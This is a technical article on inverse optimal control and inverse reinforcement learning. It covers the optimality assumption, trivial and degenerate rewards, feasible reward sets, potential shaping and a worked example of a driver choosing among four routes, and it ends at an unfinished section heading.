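# Inverse optimal control when behaviour is assumed optimal: trivial rewards and zero-probability demonstrations

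## Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse optimal control (IOC) is the problem of inferring the reward function, or equivalently the cost function, behind observed behaviour. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer specifies what counts as good performance and computes the behaviour that achieves it. Control theorists named the inverse problem in the 1960s. Machine-learning researchers later studied it as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and the reference-work entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists the two names as synonyms.

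Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. The simplest is the optimality assumption, that the behaviour exactly maximises the unknown reward. Under this assumption, many rewards are compatible with a perfect demonstrator's behaviour, including some that are uninformative. If the demonstrator makes even one mistake, there may be no informative reward under which the behaviour is optimal.

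### The decision process

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment that may be random. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that is at least 0 and below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10.

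A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, the action taken or the probabilities of the actions. A trajectory is one observed sequence of states and actions. Two functions measure how good a policy is under a given reward:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ \pi\Big]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted total reward from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$ throughout. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total reward if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. If $Q^\pi(s,a) > V^\pi(s)$ for some action $a$, the agent would gain by switching to $a$ in $s$. A policy is optimal exactly when there is no such action in any state.

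The forward problem is to find an optimal policy when the reward and everything else in the MDP are known. The optimal value $V^*$ satisfies Bellman's equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big],$$

which has a single solution. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that compares the economic and the machine-learning literature, add that in general just one action attains the maximum in each state. An optimal agent therefore has no reason to randomise, except between actions that tie. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, draw attention to a side effect: the optimal action does not vary smoothly with the reward. Raise the reward of a rival action slightly and usually nothing happens. Raise it past a threshold and the behaviour switches all at once.

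In most applications the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of states and actions chosen by the analyst. With the features collected in a vector $\phi(s,a)$, the reward is $R(s,a) = w^\top\phi(s,a)$, where the weights $w$ are unknown. The reward of a whole trajectory is then the weights applied to its feature counts, which are the totals of each feature along the trajectory, discounted if the problem uses discounting. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled taxi driving around Pittsburgh this way in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their states were more than 300,000 road segments, and they described each path by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left and right turns. The weighted total was a cost, meaning a negative reward, which they assumed drivers were keeping low.

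Linearity makes the inference tractable, but it also means that two trajectories with equal feature counts earn the same reward whatever the weights are. A preference for something outside the feature list, such as scenery, can therefore affect the inferred weights only through listed features that correlate with it.

### From behaviour back to reward

The inverse problem has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but observed behaviour is given instead of the reward. The task is to find a reward for which that behaviour is optimal.

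In the RAND memorandum *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) worked back from an optimal policy and its constraints to the criterion functions that lead to it, in some simple cases. A year later Kalman gave the problem its classical form: given a control law, find all performance indices for which it is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with quadratic costs and one control variable, and found that some stable control laws are not optimal for any such cost. Ng and Russell (2000) extended the problem to MDPs in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

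Early interest in the inverse problem came partly from dissatisfaction with the forward problem. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, described designers who tried one performance index after another until the resulting controller looked good. The real criterion was the designer's judgement, and the index was adjusted to satisfy it. They argued that it might be better to take a given controller and ask what it is optimal for. They applied the idea to published mathematical models of human operators, on the hypothesis that a person at the controls is optimising something. The results were inconclusive, and some of the models did not fit the theory at all. Because a free choice of loss function allows any control system to be declared optimal, even an unstable one, they restricted the admissible problems before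 they began.

Behavioural cloning copies behaviour directly, by fitting a rule from states to actions, instead of inferring a reward. Chen, Monfort and colleagues observe in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* that such rules often generalise poorly when some aspect of the decision process changes, whereas a reward defined over abstract properties can carry over to new states and actions with similar descriptions. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of 1976. People's decision rules are their best responses to circumstances, so the rules change when circumstances do, and a model fitted to the old rules mispredicts.

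Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars and has rarely changed it. There is therefore almost no record of how Danes behave under a low tax for a model to imitate. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated other rates. Their model predicted that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such predictions are reliable only if the preferences were recovered accurately.

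Another, more practical reason to infer rewards from behaviour is that they are hard to write by hand. Engineers spend much effort adjusting them until the optimal policy does what they intended, and demonstrations can replace some of that work. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It used a reward model with 360 million parameters and improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

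Not all of these motives require recovering the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is enough for a robot that has to match a human driver on the same roads, but not for a biologist who wants to know what an animal is pursuing, or for a forecaster whose subject will soon face different roads or taxes. For them, a wrong reward is a failure even if it reproduces today's behaviour, and today's data will not reveal the error.

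### Three strengths of the optimality assumption

"The behaviour is optimal" can mean several things, depending on what the analyst claims to have observed.

In the most favourable version of the inverse problem, the analyst knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in every state, and that policy is optimal. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms assume this. The assumption is idealised but useful, because any ambiguity that remains cannot be due to scarce data.

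In a more realistic version of the problem, the analyst has only a finite set of trajectories sampled from an optimal policy. Ng and Russell's remaining algorithm handles this case. The analyst must now both estimate the policy and infer a reward from it. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) treats the two tasks together. It replaces the expert's policy and the transition probabilities with estimates from samples and bounds the resulting error. As Cao and colleagues note, counting how often each action occurs in a state gives the right probabilities in the limit, provided that the state keeps recurring. But an exactly optimal agent avoids bad states, so what it would do there may stay unknown however long the analyst watches.

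The third version drops the policy and assumes that each observed trajectory is itself optimal. *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* (2014) starts from a database of trajectories and looks for a cost under which all of them are optimal. This formulation does not specify how often each trajectory occurs, or whether trajectories outside the database are also optimal.

When actions have deterministic outcomes, every trajectory sampled from an optimal policy is optimal. When outcomes are random, an optimal policy can produce trajectories that are worse than the alternatives would have been. Suppose a motorway takes 20 minutes on nine days in ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, while a back road always takes 30. A driver who wants the lowest average time should take the motorway, which averages 24 minutes. On the tenth day, however, the motorway takes twice as long as the back road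 would have. An analyst who required each trip to be the best in hindsight would wrongly judge this driver to be irrational.

All three versions exclude mistakes, but not every definition of the field does. The reference-work entry describes the behaviour as "(nearly) optimal", whereas Ng and Russell wrote only of optimal behaviour.

### When is an inverse problem well-posed?

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a mathematical problem to be well-posed: a solution exists, is unique, and varies continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of them is ill-posed. TU Berlin's *Hadamard Well-Posedness* restates these conditions for inverse problems in terms of the forward map from causes to effects. Existence means that every possible effect has a cause, uniqueness that no two causes share an effect, and stability that a small change in the effect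 implies only a small change in the cause. Here the causes are rewards and the effects are optimal behaviours.

Nakano (2020), in *Inverse stochastic optimal controls*, checked these conditions for a problem in which the whole cost function is known except for one positive number $\theta$, the weight on control effort. He gave an example in which they fail even in this case. The system is $dX/dt = u^2X$ with a non-negative starting point, and the cost is the final value $X(T)$ plus $\theta$ times the integral of $u^2$. Any nonzero $u$ increases the effort penalty and cannot lower $X(T)$, so doing nothing is optimal for every $\theta$, and the observed behaviour gives no information about $\theta$. Under further smoothness conditions, and provided that the demonstrator sometimes acts and is not always at the limits of the available controls, Nakano proved that $\theta$ is unique and depends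 continuously on the observed control. The result is encouraging but applies only when the rest of the cost function is known.

When the whole reward is unknown, uniqueness is the first condition to fail. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. This warning appears in Ziebart and colleagues (2008), *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (2017) and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026).

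A solution always exists, but only because the zero reward fits any behaviour. It is more useful to require an informative reward, under which some policies are better than others, but there may not be one. Chen and colleagues point out that when the demonstrations are noisy, degenerate solutions may be the only ones left. Excluding trivial rewards to avoid having too many solutions may therefore leave none.

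Stability is hard to define when uniqueness fails, because continuity is a property of functions and the data do not determine a single reward. Some recent work restores well-posedness by changing what counts as a solution. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) takes this approach and seeks the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. This set is unique by construction and makes the ambiguity explicit, but anyone who needs a single reward must still choose one from it.

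### The route example

A small example illustrates these difficulties. A driver has four possible routes to work, and an observer records two features of each route, its length in miles and its number of turns.

| Route | Miles | Turns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | $2w_1 + 8w_2$ |
| B | 8 | 2 | $8w_1 + 2w_2$ |
| C | 6 | 6 | $6w_1 + 6w_2$ |
| D | 8 | 8 | $8w_1 + 8w_2$ |

The cost of a route is $w_1 \times \text{miles} + w_2 \times \text{turns}$, and its reward is minus the cost. The observer knows the table and wants to find the weights. The weights can be positive or negative unless an argument requires a restriction. A driver who likes long drives has a negative $w_1$, and one who enjoys corners has a negative $w_2$.

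This decision process has one state with a real choice, home, and four actions, the routes. Each route leads with certainty to work, where the process ends with no further reward. A policy assigns a probability to each route, and a trajectory is one trip. Discounting has no effect. The action value of a route is its reward, and the optimal value at home is the largest of the four rewards. Because the transitions are deterministic, a driver who follows an optimal policy makes only optimal trips.

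The clean dataset has ten trips by route A, and the noisy dataset has nine by A and one by C. These frequencies are enough to copy the driver's choices while A is open. If roadworks close A, a policy copied from the clean data gives no prediction, because the data include no trips by any other route. If we knew the driver's two weights, we could still rank B, C and D.

The records differ in a single trip, and nothing in them explains it. The driver may have missed a junction, had an errand near C, or cared that morning about something other than miles and turns. The optimality assumption rules out all of these explanations, so the trip by C must count as just as deliberate and correct as the nine by A.

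## The set of rewards that make a behaviour optimal

When the analyst knows the demonstrator's whole policy and that policy is exactly optimal, the set of rewards that fit it can be characterised exactly. Ng and Russell derived this characterisation in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and used the word "degeneracy" for the problem that the set is large.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

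Suppose that there are $n$ states and that the reward $R$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each state. Relabel the actions in each state so that the policy always takes action $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose row $i$ holds the probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $i$. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R.$$

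The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1. Now let the agent take some other action $a$ once, in state $i$, and return to the policy afterwards. It earns $R(i)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state under $a$. Since $R(i)$ is the same whatever the agent does, it drops out of the comparison, and the policy is optimal exactly when $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition, which must hold in every component and for every other action $a$:

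$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ \ge\ 0.$$

Row $i$ of the matrix in front of $R$ gives, for each state, how many more discounted future visits the agent makes to that state if it takes $a_1$ in state $i$ instead of $a$. An entry is negative if the agent makes fewer visits. The condition is that, for every row, the sum of the entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state, is at least zero.

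Now let $R$ equal a constant $c$ in every state. Then $V$ equals $c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. The rows of $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$ each sum to 1, so $P_{a_1}V$ and $P_aV$ both equal $c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, and their difference is zero. Every inequality therefore holds with equality for any policy. Changing the policy moves visits between states without changing their discounted total, so all policies have the same value when every visit earns the same reward.

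Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the rows as points in $n$-dimensional space. A reward fits if all the points lie on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to it, or on the plane itself. They described a case where the points surround the origin and no non-zero reward fits. This case cannot arise, because the entries of each row sum to zero. All the points therefore lie in the plane perpendicular to the constant rewards, so non-zero constant rewards always fit.

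Sometimes only constant rewards make the behaviour optimal. Suppose there are two states, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. If it stays in both, state 1 must be worth at least as much as state 2 and vice versa, so the two rewards are equal. The agent may be staying because moving is tiring, but a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent the effort of moving.

The condition also depends on transition probabilities, which the analyst may have to estimate. If the only informative rewards satisfy some of the inequalities with equality, a tiny estimation error can change whether they meet the condition, and Komanduru and Honorio concluded that no finite sample is enough for a guarantee. They therefore assumed that some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 satisfies every inequality by a margin of at least $\beta$. With $k$ actions, and every state reachable in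 one step from the start, their method needs on the order of $n^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$ samples to find, with high probability, a reward that satisfies the condition under the true transitions.

### Rewards that depend on the state and the action

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, restated and proved the theorem for rewards $r(s,a)$ that can differ between actions. Write $R_\pi$ for the rewards of the policy's own actions and $R_a$ for the rewards of action $a$, with one entry per state. The condition becomes

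$$R_\pi - R_a + \gamma(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R_\pi \ \ge\ 0 \quad\text{for every } a.$$

If the reward does not depend on the action, the first two terms cancel and the condition reduces to the earlier one. The left-hand side is $V^\pi(s)-Q^\pi(s,a)$, the amount the agent loses by taking $a$ once in state $s$ and then returning to its policy. We write $g(s,a)$ for this loss. Much of the literature uses its negative, the advantage, and *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* defines the feasible set by requiring that no action has a positive advantage in any state.

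An inequality of this kind tests a reward that someone has already proposed. A formula that generates every fitting reward is more useful, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*. In the notation used here, a reward makes the policy optimal exactly when it has the form

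$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\,|\,s,a] - g(s,a),$$

where $V$ is any function of the state, $g$ is never negative, and $g$ is zero on every action that the policy takes.

Suppose first that the policy is optimal under $r$. Let $V$ be its value function and $g$ the loss just defined. The formula then follows by rearranging the definition of $Q^\pi$. No deviation from an optimal policy gains anything, so $g$ is never negative. The value of a state is the average of the action values over the actions the policy takes there, so the average loss over those actions is zero. Since none of these losses is negative, each must be zero.

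Conversely, the policy is optimal for any reward $r$ computed from the formula with any $V$ and any permitted $g$. Since $g$ is zero on the policy's own actions, $V(s)$ equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expectation of $V(s')$ under the policy. Only the policy's value function satisfies this equation in every state, so $V$ is that value function. The action value of any $a$ is then $V(s)-g(s,a)$, which never exceeds $V(s)$, so the policy is optimal. If the policy is deterministic and $g$ is positive on every action it does not take, it is the only optimal policy.

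*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also gives a version for problems with a fixed number of steps, but puts a plus sign before the expected next value. The derivation requires a minus, as in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

The formula also shows that the feasible set is a convex cone, which means that adding two fitting rewards, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another fitting reward. The sum fits because the two $V$s add up to another function of the state and the two $g$s add up to another permitted loss. The set has no largest or smallest member, and it contains the average of any two of its members.

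### Trivial rewards

A reward is trivial if every policy is optimal under it. In terms of the formula, the trivial rewards are those with $g=0$ everywhere:

$$r(s,a) = V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\,|\,s,a].$$

If $r$ has this form, every action in state $s$ is worth exactly $V(s)$, so all policies have the same value and every policy is optimal. Conversely, if every policy is optimal, then for any action in any state, some optimal policy takes it, so taking it loses no value and $g$ is zero there.

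Setting $V=0$ gives the zero reward, and setting $V$ to $c/(1-\gamma)$ gives the constant reward $c$. Other choices of $V$ give trivial rewards that are much harder to recognise. In the example with two states, let $\gamma=0.9$, $V(1)=10$ and $V(2)=0$. The formula gives these rewards:

| State | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | −9 |

An agent that starts in state 1 earns a discounted total of 10 whatever it does, although the table seems to show a strong preference for leaving state 1 and a strong dislike of going back. Staying forever earns 1 per step, which adds up to 10 after discounting. Moving at once and then staying in state 2 earns 10 and then nothing. Moving back and forth earns $10-8.1$ in the first two steps and continues in the same way with further discounting, so the total is again 10. The totals are equal because the reward is potential shaping applied to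 the zero reward.

A constant reward is trivial if the process never ends, but it may not be if the task stops when the agent reaches a goal. Mathematically, stopping means entering a state where the reward is zero forever, so a reward that is constant during the task is not constant over the whole process. A reward of −1 per step until the goal makes the fastest route there optimal, while +1 per step makes it optimal to avoid the goal. In the route example, every trip ends after one decision, so giving all four routes the same reward is trivial.

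### The same set from linear programming

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, are mainly interested in imperfect demonstrators, but they begin with a perfect one and reach the feasible set from linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The forward problem has two equivalent versions in this form. One looks for the lowest values $v(s)$ that satisfy

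$$v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\,|\,s,a]\quad\text{for every state and action.}$$

The other looks for the best occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, which is the normalised discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair of state and action. The total to maximise is the sum of $r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$. At the optimum the two versions give the same number. A demonstrator with occupancy $d_e$ is therefore optimal exactly when some $v$ satisfies all the inequalities and

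$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s)\ =\ \sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d_e(s,a),$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states.

This is the earlier formula in another notation. Let the slack $g(s,a)$ be the amount by which the left side of each inequality exceeds the right. Rearranging gives $r(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\,|\,s,a]-g(s,a)$ with $g\ge 0$. If we substitute this into the equation, its two sides differ by the sum of $g(s,a)\,d_e(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs. No term is negative, so the equation holds only if $g$ is zero on every pair that the demonstrator visits.

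Because the condition applies only to states the demonstrator visits, this set is larger than the earlier one whenever the demonstrator never reaches some states. In those states, $g$ may be positive for every action, so the demonstrator's plans there need not be good. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that earlier definitions were more restrictive because they assumed the expert's policy was defined everywhere.

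The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. A reward is a direction in the same space, and the optimal policies are those whose occupancy measures lie furthest in that direction. Kim and colleagues show that the rewards that make a demonstrator optimal form the normal cone at the demonstrator's occupancy measure $d_e$, which is the set of directions in which no point of the polytope lies further than $d_e$. If every state is reachable, the trivial rewards are the directions perpendicular to the whole polytope, and every policy is optimal under them.

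Because all the constraints are linear, a standard solver can find a member of the set in polynomial time. With 10 states and 4 actions, the linear programme has 50 unknowns, 40 for the reward and 10 for $v$. A reward that fits the behaviour is therefore easy to compute, and the difficulty is that many others fit it too.

### How much a policy reveals about the reward

Stay with 10 states and 4 actions. The reward is then a list of 40 numbers. A deterministic policy takes one action in each state, so it demonstrates 10 of the 40 pairs, and the formula leaves the following free:

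| Part of the reward | How many numbers | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 10 | none |
| $g$ on actions the policy takes | 10 | must be zero |
| $g$ on the other actions | 30 | must not be negative |

The free numbers are the 10 in $V$ and the 30 in $g$, and different choices of these 40 numbers always give different rewards. The feasible set is therefore 40-dimensional, like the space of all rewards. Complete knowledge of an optimal policy gives 30 inequalities, which exclude part of the space without lowering its dimension. It does not fix any of the 40 numbers or give any equation between them. The trivial rewards form a 10-dimensional subspace, one dimension for each free number in $V$, and every policy's feasible set contains all of them.

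The dimension falls only if the demonstrator randomises. An optimal agent that takes two actions in the same state must be indifferent between them, which forces one more value of $g$ to zero and leaves 39 dimensions. If it takes all four actions in every state, all of $g$ is zero and only the trivial rewards remain.

Information can also be counted in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. There are $4^{10} = 2^{20}$ deterministic policies, so learning which one the demonstrator follows supplies at most 20 bits about the reward, and fewer if the observer did not consider all the policies equally likely beforehand. Placing each of the 40 numbers in one of ten bands would take about 133 bits. Observing the same demonstrator for longer in the same environment cannot make up the difference, because the 20-bit limit already applies to an observer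 who knows what the demonstrator does in every state.

Twenty bits of information about the reward can still be useful, because they narrow the possible rewards to a feasible set that holds, on average, about a millionth of the observer's prior probability. This is all the information needed by someone who only wants to know which action is best in each state of this environment. But the feasible set is unbounded in some directions, and it includes rewards under which the demonstrated actions matter enormously and others under which they hardly matter.

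### The weights that fit route A

In the clean dataset of the route example, the driver always takes route A. Under the optimality assumption, A costs no more than any other route, and each comparison gives one inequality for the weights $w_1$ on miles and $w_2$ on turns:

| Comparison | Extra cost of the other route | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | $6w_1-6w_2$ | $w_2\le w_1$ |
| A against C | $4w_1-2w_2$ | $w_2\le 2w_1$ |
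| A against D | $6w_1$ | $w_1\ge 0$ |

The extra costs are the values of $g$ for B, C and D. Any weights with $w_1\ge 0$ and $w_2\le w_1$ also satisfy the condition from C, so route A is optimal exactly when these two inequalities hold.

These weights fill a wedge in the plane with $w_1$ on the horizontal axis and $w_2$ on the vertical axis. The wedge runs from straight down, where only turns matter and the driver likes them, round to the diagonal, where the driver dislikes a turn as much as a mile. It covers 135 of the 360 degrees of possible directions. If all directions were equally likely beforehand, ten trips by A would supply $\log_2(360/135)$, or about 1.4 bits. A single trip would supply the same amount, because one choice of A by an optimal driver already implies all three inequalities.

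The weights in the wedge describe very different drivers. With weights (1, 0), the driver cares only about distance and takes A because it is the shortest route, at 2 miles. With weights (1, −1), the driver dislikes miles and likes turns. The costs of A, B, C and D are then −6, 6, 0 and 0, so the driver takes A again. With weights (1, −10), the driver would go up to ten extra miles for one more turn, but still takes A because no route has more turns and A is the shortest of those with eight. The weight on turns is negative in 90 of the wedge's 135 degrees, so two thirds of the directions that make A optimal describe a driver who likes turning.

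An analyst may find it absurd that drivers would enjoy corners, and so add an assumption that the trips don't supply, that both weights are non-negative. The trips then leave 45 of the 90 permitted degrees, so they supply one bit of information, which is that the driver's penalty for a turn is no greater than the penalty for a mile.

### Why forbidding the zero reward is not enough

Forbidding the zero reward does not remove every degenerate solution. To fix the scale of the reward, Kim and colleagues require its entries to be non-negative and to sum to 1, which rules out zero but still allows a constant reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, the constant reward assigns 0.025 to every state-action pair. They give it as an example of the degenerate solutions that remain, and warn that a solver given only the constraints may return it, depending on how the solver breaks ties.

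The analyst could also forbid constants, but rewards like the one in the two-state table would still be allowed. Requiring $g$ to be positive somewhere would exclude every trivial reward, but not rewards that are almost trivial. If an informative reward fits, replacing its $g$ with $\varepsilon g$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, gives another nontrivial reward that fits and ranks all policies in the same order. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this reward gets arbitrarily close to a trivial one. In the 40-dimensional example, the requirement removes only a 10-dimensional subspace, which has no volume, and leaves all the rewards next to it.

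The route example shows the same thing. Only $w_1=w_2=0$ makes all four routes cost the same, so that is the only trivial point to forbid. Weights of (0.000001, 0) are still allowed, but they make the worst route cost only six millionths more than the best. A planning program that stops within a thousandth of the optimum could then return any of the four routes.

Fixing the total size of $g$ does not remove the problem either. If the losses in the 40-number example must sum to 1, a reward can still put almost all the loss on one action in one state and a billionth on each of the others. The demonstrator would still be uniquely optimal, although its choice would hardly matter in nine of the ten states.

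To exclude such rewards, the analyst has to set a minimum loss, called a margin, for every action the demonstrator did not take. No amount of behavioural data can determine how large the margin should be, because an exactly optimal agent acts the same way whether a mistake would reduce its reward by one unit or a billionth of a unit.

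## Different non-trivial rewards behind the same behaviour

Even after an analyst has chosen a margin and excluded the trivial rewards and their near neighbours, many informative rewards fit the same behaviour. The formula $r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')|s,a]-g(s,a)$ shows where they can differ:

| Change to the reward | In the formula | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply it by a positive number | $V$ and $g$ grow or shrink together | The ranking of all policies |
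| Potential shaping | $V$ changes, $g$ does not | The ranking of all policies |
| New losses for actions never taken | $g$ changes on those actions | The optimal policy |
| New rewards in states never visited | $V$ and $g$ change in those states | The behaviour in visited states |

Rescaling the weights changes only their units, so (1, 0) and (1000, 0) fit the driver's trips equally well. The scale matters once the analyst adds something measured in other units. If the council puts a toll of 5 on route A, the total for A rises to 7 under weights (1, 0) and the driver switches to C, which has a total of 6, but under weights (1000, 0) the driver stays on A.

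Changing the losses for untaken actions can change what a driver would do if the favourite route disappeared. A driver with weights (1, 0) and another with weights (1, 0.9) both take route A every day. Under (1, 0), the loss relative to A is 6 for route B and 4 for route C, so without A the driver would switch to C. Under (1, 0.9), the loss is 0.6 for B and 2.2 for C, so the driver would switch to B.

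The reward can be almost anything in states that the demonstrator never visits. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identify the one restriction: the rewards for getting to those states must offset the rewards there, so that going does not become worthwhile. For example, a reward of 1,000 for reaching a café across the river is consistent with a driver who never crosses, if crossing has a reward of −2,000.

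Part of Skalse and colleagues' analysis assumes that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time. An action that never occurs must then be strictly worse, so a trivial reward fits only a demonstrator who takes every action in every state. This assumption is strong, because a driver with two equally good routes may well take the same one every day.

### Why potential shaping changes nothing

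Reward shaping began as a way to guide a learning program, using extra rewards, towards a goal that it would otherwise take a long time to find. The extra rewards can also teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in a lecture titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a program to ride a bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target and did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, earning the reward again on every lap.

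Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen was presenting, worked out which additions are safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and add the discounted change in it to the reward for each step:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the potential is higher near the target, the bicycle receives a bonus for approaching and loses it when it retreats. Without discounting, these additions sum to zero around any closed loop, so riding in circles yields no extra reward.

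The proof adds up the extra rewards along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ for $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$ and the second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. The same happens at every later state except the last, so the sum after $T$ steps is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Every trajectory from $s_0$ therefore gains the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the optimal policies stay the same. The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment.

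*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) traces the name "potential shaping" to physics. The energy needed to lift a weight against gravity depends only on the starting and finishing heights, and the total shaping reward likewise depends only on where a trajectory starts and ends.

Shaping lowers every policy's value and every action value at state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the difference $Q-V$ does not change. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) conclude that shaping also preserves near-optimality, so a policy that falls 3 units short of the best under the old reward falls 3 units short under the new one. They credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, which he called the transformation method.

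If a trajectory ends after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and the agent may be able to change it by influencing where or when the trajectory ends. Skalse and colleagues therefore require the potential $\Phi$ to be zero in every terminal state.

### What the converse claims

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a limited converse. If one fixed addition $F(s,a,s')$ has to be safe for every reward and under all transition probabilities, it must be potential shaping. For any other $F$, there is at least one environment and one reward $R$ for which optimising $R+F$ gives a policy that is not optimal under $R$.

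A safe $F$ must be trivial in every environment. Suppose instead that $F$ is non-trivial in some environment, so that some policies earn more of it than others. Let $R=-F/2$. Adding $F$ to $R$ gives $F/2$, and the policies that maximise $F/2$ are exactly those that minimise $R$, so the addition turns the worst policies into the best.

Conversely, only shaping rewards are trivial in every environment. If two trajectories from the same state earned different discounted totals of $F$, we could build an environment in which the agent chooses between them, and $F$ would not be trivial there. So all trajectories from $s$ must earn the same total, say $L(s)$. Separating the first step from the rest gives $L(s)=F(s,a,s')+\gamma L(s')$, so $F(s,a,s')=L(s)-\gamma L(s')$, which is potential shaping with $\Phi=-L$.

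The original proof allowed any action to lead from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues show that a much weaker condition is enough. They require only that, whenever two different next states are possible from a state, the analyst cannot rule out that different actions lead to them. For an engineer who knows that a robot moves on a grid and cannot teleport, but does not know where the walls are, shaping is still the only safe addition to the reward.

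However, an analyst who infers a reward from behaviour usually observes one demonstrator in one environment with known transitions. In that setting, the same behaviour can fit rewards that differ not only by scaling and shaping but also in the losses for untaken actions and the values of unvisited states. The converse therefore does not imply that optimal behaviour determines a reward up to scaling and shaping. Exactly optimal behaviour determines much less about the reward, although some noise models reduce the ambiguity to roughly scaling and shaping.

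### The advantage function as a reward

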